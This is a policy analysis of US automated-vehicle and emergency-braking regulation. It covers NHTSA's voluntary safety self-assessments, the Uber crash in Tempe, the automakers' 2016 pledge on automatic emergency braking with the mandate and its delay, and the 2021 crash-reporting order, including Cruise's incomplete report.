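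The first count comes from Laing's *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (2018), a Detroit News article that also shows how little pressure other companies felt. Honda said it had no plan to file soon, Hyundai said it would not release anything yet, and Volkswagen said it would file when the time was appropriate. The 2019 and 2020 counts are from the NTSB and FreightWaves, and the 2024 count is from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice renewing the agency's permission to collect the assessments. The most recent count is from NHTSA's online index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*.

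These figures do not give a true participation rate, because a company may hold a California permit and barely use it, or test only in other states. NHTSA's list of 59 companies is a better comparison, but the agency compiled it from its own index, California's permit list and companies' crash reports, and removed companies no longer operating in the country. The list therefore includes every company on the index that was still operating in the country but omits any developer that had never filed, tested in California or reported a crash. The true share of developers that had filed by 2024 was probably somewhat below the 46 percent these numbers imply.

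Cost is unlikely to explain why so many companies did not take part. NHTSA estimates that an assessment takes about 600 hours of work, worth roughly $70,600, which is small for a company running a fleet of test vehicles. In the 2025 notice, the agency expected four new assessments a year, down from the 20 implied by its previous estimate of the total workload at the same 600 hours each.

The agency was also not aware that any of the 27 companies had updated its full assessment, although two had added appendices. Some may have replaced theirs without the agency noticing, since Ford, General Motors (GM) and Waymo had all filed by September 2018 and are still on the index, yet NHTSA dated only one of the 27 documents to 2018 and none to 2017. Either way, it was not following the documents closely. Its index links to companies' websites, so an assessment can disappear when a company closes or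 takes its page down. Uber's is among the nine that have gone.

### What the filings contained

The first three filings came from GM (33 pages), Ford (44 pages) and Waymo, Google's self-driving affiliate (43 pages). Laing quoted passages from each, and an outsider could check some of those passages more fully than others.

GM reported that each of its test vehicles had two people in the front seats and controls for a human driver. Ford also reported two-person teams of a safety driver and a "co-pilot". Anyone who saw one of the cars with a single occupant could prove these statements wrong. Waymo said that it tested extensively on public roads, on a closed course and in simulation. This claim can be checked only for whether the company did these things.

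None of these passages gives a level of performance. GM promised to keep its human testers until the vehicles were "capable of safe, fully driverless operation", without specifying what results would meet that standard. Ford described its operators' training as rigorous but gave no pass rate or number of hours. A more useful statement would be that a vehicle may drive without a tester once it has completed a given distance on certain roads with fewer than a given number of serious errors. A regulator could compare that threshold with other companies' thresholds and with the later crash record.

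John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog told Laing that the three documents were more like "slick marketing brochures" than evidence of tests passed. Simpson wanted mandatory filing and was not neutral, but Ensar Becic, an NTSB project manager, reached a similar though milder view after more companies had filed. He said in 2020 that some of the documents were "quite detailed and technical" and others were marketing brochures, FreightWaves reported. Such uneven quality is to be expected when NHTSA sets no minimum content, does not review the documents, and lists weak and strong ones in the same way.

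In 2018, after an automated test vehicle had killed someone, NHTSA's deputy administrator, Heidi King, defended the voluntary approach by saying that "a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated".

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the car as a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was in control, and a test operator sat in the driver's seat. It was the first fatal crash of a test vehicle controlled by such a system.

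Uber had not filed a safety self-assessment before the crash. It published one on 2 November 2018, more than seven months later and about seven weeks before it resumed testing on public roads.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the Board's report as excerpted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The NTSB describes Uber's later software changes, which indicate what had been wrong. The new version allows for pedestrians crossing mid-block, uses an object's earlier positions to predict its path even if the classification changes, and no longer holds back braking after detecting an emergency. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more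 than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, which broke no federal standard because none required such braking.

The operator was supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and when she looked up she had about one second to react. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

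It also held Uber responsible for relying so heavily on one person's attention. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had weakened its protection against this about five months earlier by cutting the number of operators per car from two to one. Uber had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. It knew the risk was real because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

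A self-assessment under the 2017 guidance would almost certainly not have prevented the Uber crash. NHTSA only encouraged developers to consider whether it was "reasonable and appropriate" to monitor a driver's engagement. Uber had cameras, a ban on phones and a three-week training course, so it could have written an accurate and impressive account of its precautions. The 2016 version might have helped slightly more, because NHTSA would have had a signed letter and an invitation to ask questions. But the agency defined a significant update by its effect on the 15 assessment areas, and removing the second operator probably would not have counted. To find the weakness, someone would probably have had to examine Uber's testing practices and ask how often it checked the recordings.

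After the crash, Uber returned to using two operators in each car, added cameras that alert them and their supervisors to inattention, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and set up a safety department. It also lowered its cars' speed limit from 45 mph to 25 mph. A regulator would hope for such changes, and they coincided with the company's first self-assessment. The Board attributes them to the company's internal and external reviews after the crash, and its account contains no sign that the guidance played a part.

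### The Board's recommendations and NHTSA's answer

On 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA make safety self-assessments compulsory for everyone who tests automated driving systems still in development on public roads, or plans to do so (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continuously evaluate the assessments and determine whether they included appropriate safeguards, such as adequate monitoring of the operator (H-19-48).

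The Board accepted that measuring how well a system perceives its surroundings was difficult, and it did not ask for a performance standard. It argued that this difficulty made it more important for someone to review a developer's safeguards as a whole. The 12 topics already provided a basis for such a review. Federal evaluation would also help the states, 21 of which had no regulations on testing in June 2019. The Board separately urged Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them, because other developers could still test there in the way Uber had.

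In its reply of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to require the assessments. It said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and it considered the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It said it would reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement, and it asked the Board to classify its response as acceptable.

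NHTSA's reason is a much better answer to the second recommendation, on evaluating safety plans, than to the first, on requiring them. An agency that does not know how to grade plans can still require companies to submit them, and comparing 60 plans is one way to learn what a good one contains. NHTSA could have replied that requiring plans without setting criteria would only produce more promotional material. That concern is fair, and a mandate can also create bad incentives. The Board itself noted criticism of California's requirement to report how often a system disengages, because a developer could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving in riskier conditions.

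Pennsylvania had already shown that regulators can evaluate developers' safety documents before metrics are agreed. In July 2018 the state began offering testing permits, under guidance that officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced. Developers did not have to apply, but all six that tested in the state did, apparently because they valued its approval. They could submit either a state risk plan or their federal self-assessment, and two submitted the self-assessment. According to the NTSB, reviewers asked all six for further documents or clarification before granting a permit. The scheme was as voluntary as NHTSA's, but Pennsylvania's reviewers could ask follow-up questions and withhold a permit that companies wanted. It is unknown whether the scheme made testing safer, because nobody had comprehensively studied how well the states' rules worked.

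The Board rejected NHTSA's request. By February 2021 it had classified both responses as unacceptable, according to NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a letter about the agency's December 2020 advance notice on a safety framework. In the same letter, the Board called NHTSA's belief in rigorous safety analysis before road testing "probably unrealistic". NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open in June 2026. In NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a page still online in August 2026, the Board says the self-assessments have "a very limited benefit".

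### The four tests

There is no good evidence that the guidance made testing safer. Uber's conduct before the crash shows that a large developer could ignore it, and GM and Ford may well have used the two-person crews they described without it. A fair test would compare companies' practices before and after they filed, or filers' crash rates with those of similar companies that did not file, but the assessments do not contain the data for either. Some developers may have tightened their procedures while writing 600 hours' worth of documentation, but no one has reported such an effect.

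NHTSA learned little from the assessments because it did not evaluate them and their contents were not comparable between companies. According to NHTSA's 2025 notice, when the agency renewed the collection, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, objected that it does not ask developers how they will collect and share data that could "validate or contradict safety claims". The IIHS proposed that each company state where it would publish its crashes and its exposure, meaning how much its vehicles drive. Ten crashes could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on exposure. NHTSA's description of who uses the assessments mostly covers states, which use them when deciding on permits or briefing the police, and members of the public who want to understand the technology. NHTSA later used a compulsory order to collect crash data.

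The voluntary guidance coincided with a retreat from a binding rule. NHTSA announced a filing mandate in 2016, dropped it in 2017 and in 2020 cited the voluntary approach as the better alternative. This timing does not show that the guidance caused the delay. The administration preferred not to regulate, and it also claimed to lack the power to demand assessments, although its predecessor had planned to do so by rule. Congress could have settled the matter, but neither of its bills became law. In 2018, Laing reported, a Senate bill would have required safety evaluations within 90 days of enactment, and a bill passed by the House would have made the department write a mandate within two years and accept the voluntary assessments until then. The case that guidance displaced a binding requirement is much stronger in California, which deleted its own requirement within weeks of the federal change.

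NHTSA could revise the guidance easily. It replaced the whole policy after a year, without having to justify the change in the way a court would expect for a rule. In 2016 it had planned a new version about once a year, and in 2017 it promised regular updates. But nothing obliged it to make them, and the 12 topics have not changed since. The agency told the insurers' institute that a renewal of its paperwork approval could not cover changes to the 2017 guidance. It gave much the same answer to the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, when she said that simply extending the collection was insufficient. The current approval runs until 30 April 2028, by which time the topics will be more than ten years old. Cortez found the same pattern in medical software, where informal statements stayed in place for decades as the technology changed.

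## The automakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking

In 2016, NHTSA first asked developers of driverless cars for safety letters and also obtained a pledge from carmakers that was much easier to check. On 17 March, twenty companies with more than 99 percent of the US market agreed to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on nearly all their new vehicles. The pledge included a deadline and a minimum performance level, and the companies kept it. It is harder to tell how many of those vehicles would have had AEB anyway, and whether the pledge delayed a stronger rule.

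### What the companies promised

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) relies on radar, cameras or lasers, and warns the driver before it brakes. NHTSA and the IIHS, the insurers' research body, challenged the industry in September 2015 to make AEB standard. Ten companies signed up that month, and the rest joined after a series of meetings.

IIHS (2016) announced deadlines of 1 September 2022 for vehicles with a gross weight of up to 8,500 pounds and 1 September 2025 for those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups. A company had to equip 95 percent of the vehicles it built in the year starting on each date, but it had two more years for cars with manual gearboxes. The companies would report their progress annually, and NHTSA and the IIHS would publish it. The pledge included no intermediate targets or penalties.

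The pledge set a low performance standard. In the IIHS's tests, a car drives toward a stationary target at 12 mph and again at 25 mph. To qualify, the system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify even if it hit the target at 20 mph in the faster test, with 64 percent of the energy it would have had without braking. The collision warning had to meet only some of the timing requirements in NHTSA's safety ratings. The pledge did not cover pedestrians, and each company vouched for its own systems. Still, the IIHS had research showing that systems at this level reduced rear-end crashes by 40 percent.

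### How quickly they installed it

The table shows the percentage of each selected company's vehicles up to 8,500 pounds that were built with qualifying AEB, in production years ending on 31 August. The figures come from the companies' own reports, collected in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*.

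| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Volvo | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 92 | 97 | 97 | over 95 | over 95 |
| Honda | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Kia | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Maserati | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| General Motors | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
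| Mitsubishi | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

By 2020, ten of the 20 companies had passed 95 percent. Ford had gone from 6 percent to 91 percent in two years. But Fiat Chrysler, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Mitsubishi were below 50 percent. In December 2023 the IIHS announced that every company had met the target for the production year that ended that August.

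The figures depend partly on what companies reported. Jaguar Land Rover's figures are zero because it had not reported that its systems met the pledge's requirements, although Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all of its 2021 models. Companies could also stop reporting once they reached 95 percent, as BMW and Tesla did, so the public might not learn if they later fell below it. Honda did report a drop, to 93 percent in 2022, and blamed supply problems.

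Automakers made much less progress on the heavier vehicles. In the 2016 announcement, they promised AEB on virtually all of them by the 2025 deadline. But the 95 percent target for that date applies to a company's light and heavy production combined. General Motors already met it in 2023, although only 6 percent of its heavier vehicles had AEB.

### NHTSA turns down a binding rule

Two months before the pledge, three consumer groups (Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen) petitioned NHTSA to require AEB by rule. They wanted the collision warning and automatic braking that the pledge later covered, plus "dynamic brake support", which adds force when a driver brakes too gently. The law gave NHTSA 120 days to answer. The agency took a year and denied the petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), dated 18 January, two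 days before a new administration took office.

NHTSA mainly argued that the pledge would be faster than a rule. It estimated that a rule would make AEB standard as many as three years later, and possibly later still. According to the IIHS, a three-year head start would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. NHTSA also expected the pledge to work together with its own safety ratings and those of the IIHS and Consumer Reports, and to produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule.

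A presidential order directs agencies to identify the market failure that makes a rule necessary. NHTSA found no evidence of a market failure, since companies were already installing the technology. It preferred to spend its time on other rules, including one on AEB for heavy trucks. But it denied the petition "without prejudice", promised to monitor the companies, and said it could begin a rulemaking later if one proved necessary.

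Much of this argument depended on the three-year figure, for which NHTSA cited only its own press release. NHTSA also treated the pledge and a rule as alternatives, though it could have welcomed the pledge for 2022 and started work on a rule for 2025. Only one of its reasons, that its staff had other work, clearly counts against doing both.

In a May 2016 letter, the petitioners had called the pledge's performance bar far too weak (Center for Auto Safety, 2016). A car that slowed from 12 mph to 2 mph would pass, they wrote, while Honda was already selling cars that could stop from 40 mph and Europe's safety ratings required a stop from 43.5 mph. They also pointed out that nobody could enforce the pledge. An automaker must recall a vehicle that fails a federal standard, but a company that broke the pledge would face no compliance test or recall and could abandon its promise without telling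 the public.

They were less convincing on speed. They compared the pledge's deadline, more than six years away, with the Transportation Secretary's estimate that a rule takes three to four years. That estimate covers writing the rule but not the time carmakers then get to comply. When NHTSA eventually wrote an AEB standard, it took about three years from announcement to final text, and then gave carmakers more than five years to comply.

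The petitioners' most serious charge, that NHTSA had negotiated "behind closed doors" to avert a rule, is only partly right. The first ten companies had signed up in September 2015, four months before the petition. NHTSA put minutes of its meetings with the industry in a public docket, and they mention a January 2016 meeting with outside groups, including Consumer Watchdog and Public Citizen. The announcement of the pledge contained no promise to hold back a rule and referred to NHTSA's continuing regulatory work. But ten months later NHTSA relied on the pledge when it refused to make a rule, so the pledge had the effect the petitioners feared, whether or not anyone had planned it.

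### A rule after all

NHTSA announced in its spring 2021 agenda that it would propose an AEB standard. In November 2021 Congress required such a standard for all passenger vehicles but let the agency set the level of performance.

The proposal followed in June 2023. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, NHTSA credited the pledge with bringing AEB to about 90 percent of new vehicles, but only about 65 percent could pass the tests in its safety ratings. The great majority of deaths and injuries happened at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge did not cover. NHTSA had also tested cars from model years 2019 and 2020, and many could repeatedly avoid a collision at higher speeds than its ratings required. The agency no longer expected ratings and promises to be enough and concluded that only regulation could bring effective systems to every vehicle.

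The other main reason was pedestrian deaths, which had risen from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019. Most of these pedestrians died in the dark. Buyers get much of the benefit of a system that avoids other cars, but pedestrian detection mainly protects other people, which weakens the 2017 finding of no market failure. NHTSA doubted that its ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly.

The pledge made the rule cheaper to comply with. Carmakers had already fitted most vehicles with the sensors and other hardware, so NHTSA expected nearly all vehicles to need only better software. The agency estimated the cost at $354 million a year, including adding radar as a second sensor on the 5 percent of vehicles that would need it.

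NHTSA issued the final standard, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, in May 2024. In tests, a car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. It must also avoid pedestrians, in daylight and in darkness. Outside the tests, the system must work at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and reduce injuries by 24,321, compared with a market in which every new vehicle had some form of AEB. In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA had also estimated 362 lives saved, 238 of them pedestrians.

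The proposal would have given carmakers three years to meet most of the requirements and four to meet the rest. NHTSA accepted that the technology needed more time and set a single deadline of 1 September 2029.

### Can carmakers meet it?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, objecting mainly to the ban on any contact. In NHTSA's 2023 tests with a vehicle ahead, only one car avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. The Alliance wanted the agency to allow contact at up to 6.2 mph and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven runs, as NHTSA's safety ratings do. It also argued that the tested cars did not show the standard was feasible, because their makers had designed them only to meet the 2016 pledge.

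That last argument helps NHTSA more than the Alliance. If a car nearly passes a test it wasn't designed to pass, a company that designs for the test should be able to do better. In its reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024), NHTSA noted that this car also cost less than the average new vehicle. It cited IIHS tests at 43.5 mph in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10 percent to 56 percent between model years 2023 and 2024. The law also allows NHTSA to issue "technology-forcing" standards, which require more than current products can do. The agency made some technical corrections and rejected the Alliance's main requests.

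The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance sued on 17 January 2025, three days before another change of administration. The court paused the case in February at the government's request, and in March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing to give carmakers two more years.

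NHTSA formally proposed a two-year delay to its automatic emergency braking mandate on 24 November 2026. Large carmakers would have until 1 September 2031 to comply, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency finalizes the change.

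Safety advocates oppose the delay. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, calls it unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years and 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. Chase, who leads an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, also finds it inconsistent that the department is speeding up approval of driverless vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

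The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that carmakers can meet the requirement, because it includes systems built to a far lower standard. But NHTSA's test results are not strong evidence that they can't. Carmakers designed the 2025 models years before the deadline, and NHTSA argued in 2024 that a standard can be practicable even if no current vehicle passes every test. NHTSA's case would be stronger if its announcement had included how far short the best cars fell. By its 2024 estimates, a two-year delay could lead to up to 724 more deaths and about 49,000 more injuries. Those numbers would be lower if many carmakers complied early as they redesigned their models, which NHTSA expected in 2024.

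Carmakers may now have less reason to do so. According to *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, a change to the compliance date was already on the department's agenda in September 2025. This kind of scope-and-schedule announcement can slow preparation instead of prompting it, because a company that expects more time can put off the work before any delay is official.

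### What the pledge added

Safety ratings would have spread AEB to some extent without the pledge. NHTSA decided in November 2015 to recommend AEB in its ratings from model year 2018, and the IIHS already tested for it. NHTSA has observed that only about 70 percent of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-visibility technology while those features were in its ratings. If AEB would also have stopped at 70 percent, the pledge accounts for about 20 of the 90 percentage points recorded for 2022. However, NHTSA later required both earlier technologies, so it is unknown how widely they would have spread through ratings alone.

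Several companies were clearly adding AEB anyway. Honda and Subaru offered it on many of their 2016 models, which were on sale before the pledge. Toyota planned to have it on 25 of its 30 models by 2017, and Volvo on all of its models by 2018. Cars take years to design, so much of this work had probably begun before the talks of late 2015. Consumer Reports thought carmakers were also beginning to see AEB as a feature buyers expected on any new car.

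The best evidence that the pledge had an effect comes from the slow companies. In the last year before the deadline, General Motors went from 73 to 98 percent, Jaguar Land Rover from 75 to 99, Maserati from 71 to 96 and Porsche from 70 to 96. Stellantis had jumped from 43 to 96 percent the year before. Three of these five companies ended up one point above the target, which would be unlikely if they were responding only to customers. The coming federal standard does not explain the timing either, because its compliance date was still years away. Some of the rise may have been recovery from parts shortages like the one that set Honda back.

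If companies like these build 30 percent of new vehicles, and the pledge raised the share of their vehicles with AEB by 25 percentage points, it would have added 7.5 points to the national figure. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the rise in the table. A better estimate would need a comparison group, and there isn't one, because the companies that signed sell almost every new car in the country.

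The official forecast of the benefit is also modest. Preventing 28,000 crashes over three years comes to about 9,300 a year, compared with 2.1 million rear-end crashes in 2015. The IIHS later raised its forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025, using research that found AEB with a warning cut rear-end crashes by half.

The petitioners' prediction that weak targets would "freeze" the technology for a decade turned out to be mostly wrong. By late 2022, most companies' standard systems earned the IIHS's higher grade of "superior", and many could detect pedestrians. For its 2023 safety awards, the IIHS dropped the test behind the pledge, because it no longer separated good systems from bad ones, and added a test of pedestrian detection at night. The pledge's requirements stayed the same. Tightening them would have needed the agreement of 20 companies, while the IIHS could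 change its awards by itself.

The annual reports recorded how many vehicles had AEB but not how well it worked. For its 2023 proposal, NHTSA relied on its own track tests and on IIHS research into real crashes, including a study of crashes from 2009 to 2016, nearly all of them before the pledge. The study looked for conditions in which cars with AEB still hit the vehicle ahead unusually often, such as turns, icy roads and 70 mph speed limits. At least one of these conditions was present in 25.3 percent of the rear-end crashes caused by cars with AEB, compared with 15.9 percent of those caused by cars without it.

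### Heavy trucks, where NHTSA agreed to write a rule

In October 2015 NHTSA granted a petition to begin rulemaking to require AEB on heavy trucks. It later refused a similar petition for cars. The pledge did not cover heavy trucks, so what happened with them gives some idea of what might have happened with cars if NHTSA had granted both petitions.

The truck petition has not yet produced a rule. NHTSA and the federal agency that regulates trucking companies published a proposal only in mid-2023, after Congress had ordered them to act. They scheduled a final rule but later decided to issue a second proposal instead, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA pumps the brakes on new trucking regulations*. Overdrive's *Trump regs agenda updates timelines for broker transparency, emergency braking, other rules* reported that the agencies aimed to publish the second proposal by the end of the year. They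 later moved the date to July 2026, by which time they had missed Congress's deadline, as the trucking site Trucksafe noted. That month Sidley still listed the second proposal as planned, almost eleven years after NHTSA granted the petition.

Cars therefore had a final standard first, although NHTSA had refused in 2017 to start writing one. The pledge may be part of the reason, since it had already put the hardware in most cars and made a demanding rule cheaper to meet. But two agencies have to agree on the truck rule, and it covers how trucking companies maintain the equipment as well as how manufacturers build it. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning that a granted petition can go a long time without producing a final rule. To show whether the pledge made cars safer, the comparison would need figures on how many new trucks had AEB each year. Even those figures could be hard to compare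 with the ones for cars, because truck buyers are businesses with their own reasons for wanting AEB.

### Weighing the gain against the delay

The IIHS estimates that the pledge prevented 12,000 injuries, or 20,000 in a later version of the estimate. Each year of delay to the rule results in 24,321 injuries by NHTSA's figure, which already assumes that every new vehicle has some AEB. On these numbers, the pledge did more harm than good if it delayed the 2024 standard by more than about six months, or ten months using the later IIHS estimate. If half of the original 12,000 would have avoided injury without the pledge, the break-even delay falls to three months.

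This probably makes the pledge look worse than it was. NHTSA's figure appears to cover the full lifetime of one year's new vehicles, while the IIHS counted only injuries up to 2025, when most of the cars still had years of driving ahead. NHTSA also could not have issued the 2024 standard in 2017, because detecting pedestrians in the dark was not yet practicable. The petitioners wanted something closer to the tests in the safety ratings, and NHTSA estimated that such a rule would have taken effect in about 2025. It would mainly have improved the roughly one-third of new vehicles that could not pass those tests in 2022, some of which would have improved by 2025 anyway.

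An earlier rule could also have changed the later one. NHTSA might have built on it and reached the 2024 requirements sooner, or carmakers that had just redesigned their systems to meet one standard might have fought harder against a second.

Nobody can know, either, whether NHTSA would have finished a rule for cars if it had granted the petition. The administration that took office two days after the refusal was reluctant to regulate, and in four years it did not even propose the truck rule that NHTSA had already agreed to start. If a car rule would have stalled too, the pledge delayed nothing, and even a gain of a few percentage points was worth having. If NHTSA would have finished one by 2025, drivers lost several years of a modest but enforceable standard in exchange for getting AEB somewhat earlier, mostly from the companies slowest to install it.

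## The 2021 order to report automated-vehicle crashes

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report automated-vehicle crashes instead of relying on them to volunteer the information. Its Standing General Order is legally binding, unlike guidance, but it sets no standard for how safely a vehicle must drive. A developer that reports every crash on time complies with the order, however many crashes it has. The order is an interim signal because NHTSA uses it to monitor a technology for which it has no safety standard yet.

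Before the order, NHTSA relied on news reports, referrals from police and other local bodies, and companies that chose to tell it about these crashes, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The voluntary self-assessments did not help because they described developers' precautions, not their crashes.

### What companies must report

The order rests on a federal law that lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The agency uses this power to look for safety defects, and it treats driving software as vehicle equipment that can be defective. NHTSA could issue the order without first proposing a rule, but it needed White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act and began with an emergency approval that lasted six months.

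Only companies named in the order have to report. The order named 108 companies at the start, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, and now names 106. They include carmakers, developers of driverless taxis and trucks, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm.

The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed at the same time but needs the driver's constant attention. The table gives the current deadlines from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

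| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
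| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company is therefore not exempt if its software handed control back to the driver a moment before impact. The deadline runs from when the company receives "notice", which can be a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not confirmed the facts. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

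### From a report to a recall

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, which the agency did not name.

An earlier Waymo case shows how minor crashes can lead to a recall. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of Waymo's driverless cars crashing or possibly breaking traffic laws. Some of the cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles that a competent driver would have avoided. Waymo had to report the collisions because the order then covered any automated-vehicle crash that damaged property. NHTSA must have learned some other way about the possible traffic violations that did not end in a crash.

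A single collision with a chain would probably not have led to an investigation, but several similar collisions suggested a software fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after counting 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. It had already installed corrected software across the fleet by the end of 2024, so the recall documented a completed repair. The order helped NHTSA find the pattern, but it is unclear whether Waymo would have fixed the software as quickly without an investigation.

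### What Cruise left out

The order depends on companies reporting crashes fully. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the order described the collision but omitted the dragging. The dragging was the most important fact for a regulator looking for defects, because the human driver had caused the first impact but Cruise's software had then moved the car with a person underneath it. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

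In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to report regularly on its operations, including how many miles its cars drove. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The two sums together are less than 1.5 percent of the current maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations. California had already imposed a much more serious sanction that was unavailable to NHTSA, which does not issue driverless permits. Three weeks after the crash, the state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information.

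Cruise's penalties gave other companies a reason to report fully, but they do not show how often companies leave out information. NHTSA checks reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. In 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification, arguing that this would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. That is a good reason not to require verification before filing, but it does not rule out auditing a sample afterwards.

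### Crashes that carmakers do not hear about

A company can also comply with the order and still miss serious crashes. In a March 2026 report, the NTSB examined two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the second a month later, when NTSB investigators called.

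Ford was collecting data from both cars. One of its programmes recorded the San Antonio driver's attention alerts until six seconds before impact. The Philadelphia car automatically called the emergency services and sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford had designed its data programmes to evaluate the system, and they did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

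Tesla's cars are much better than other carmakers' at sending their maker data about crashes. The NTSB counted 2,439 driver-assistance crash reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes through data sent by the car, while Ford learned of at most two that way.

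These figures do not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous. More than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers also had the equipment for Level 2 driving. Differences in how well the systems perform and how much people use them could explain part of the gap, but the NTSB considered the gap too large for performance alone to explain. It concluded that companies probably underreport these crashes and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash.

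A company that collects less crash data currently has less to report and can look safer as a result. To address this, Consumer Reports (2026) proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance be required to identify and report crashes. This would not require new equipment.

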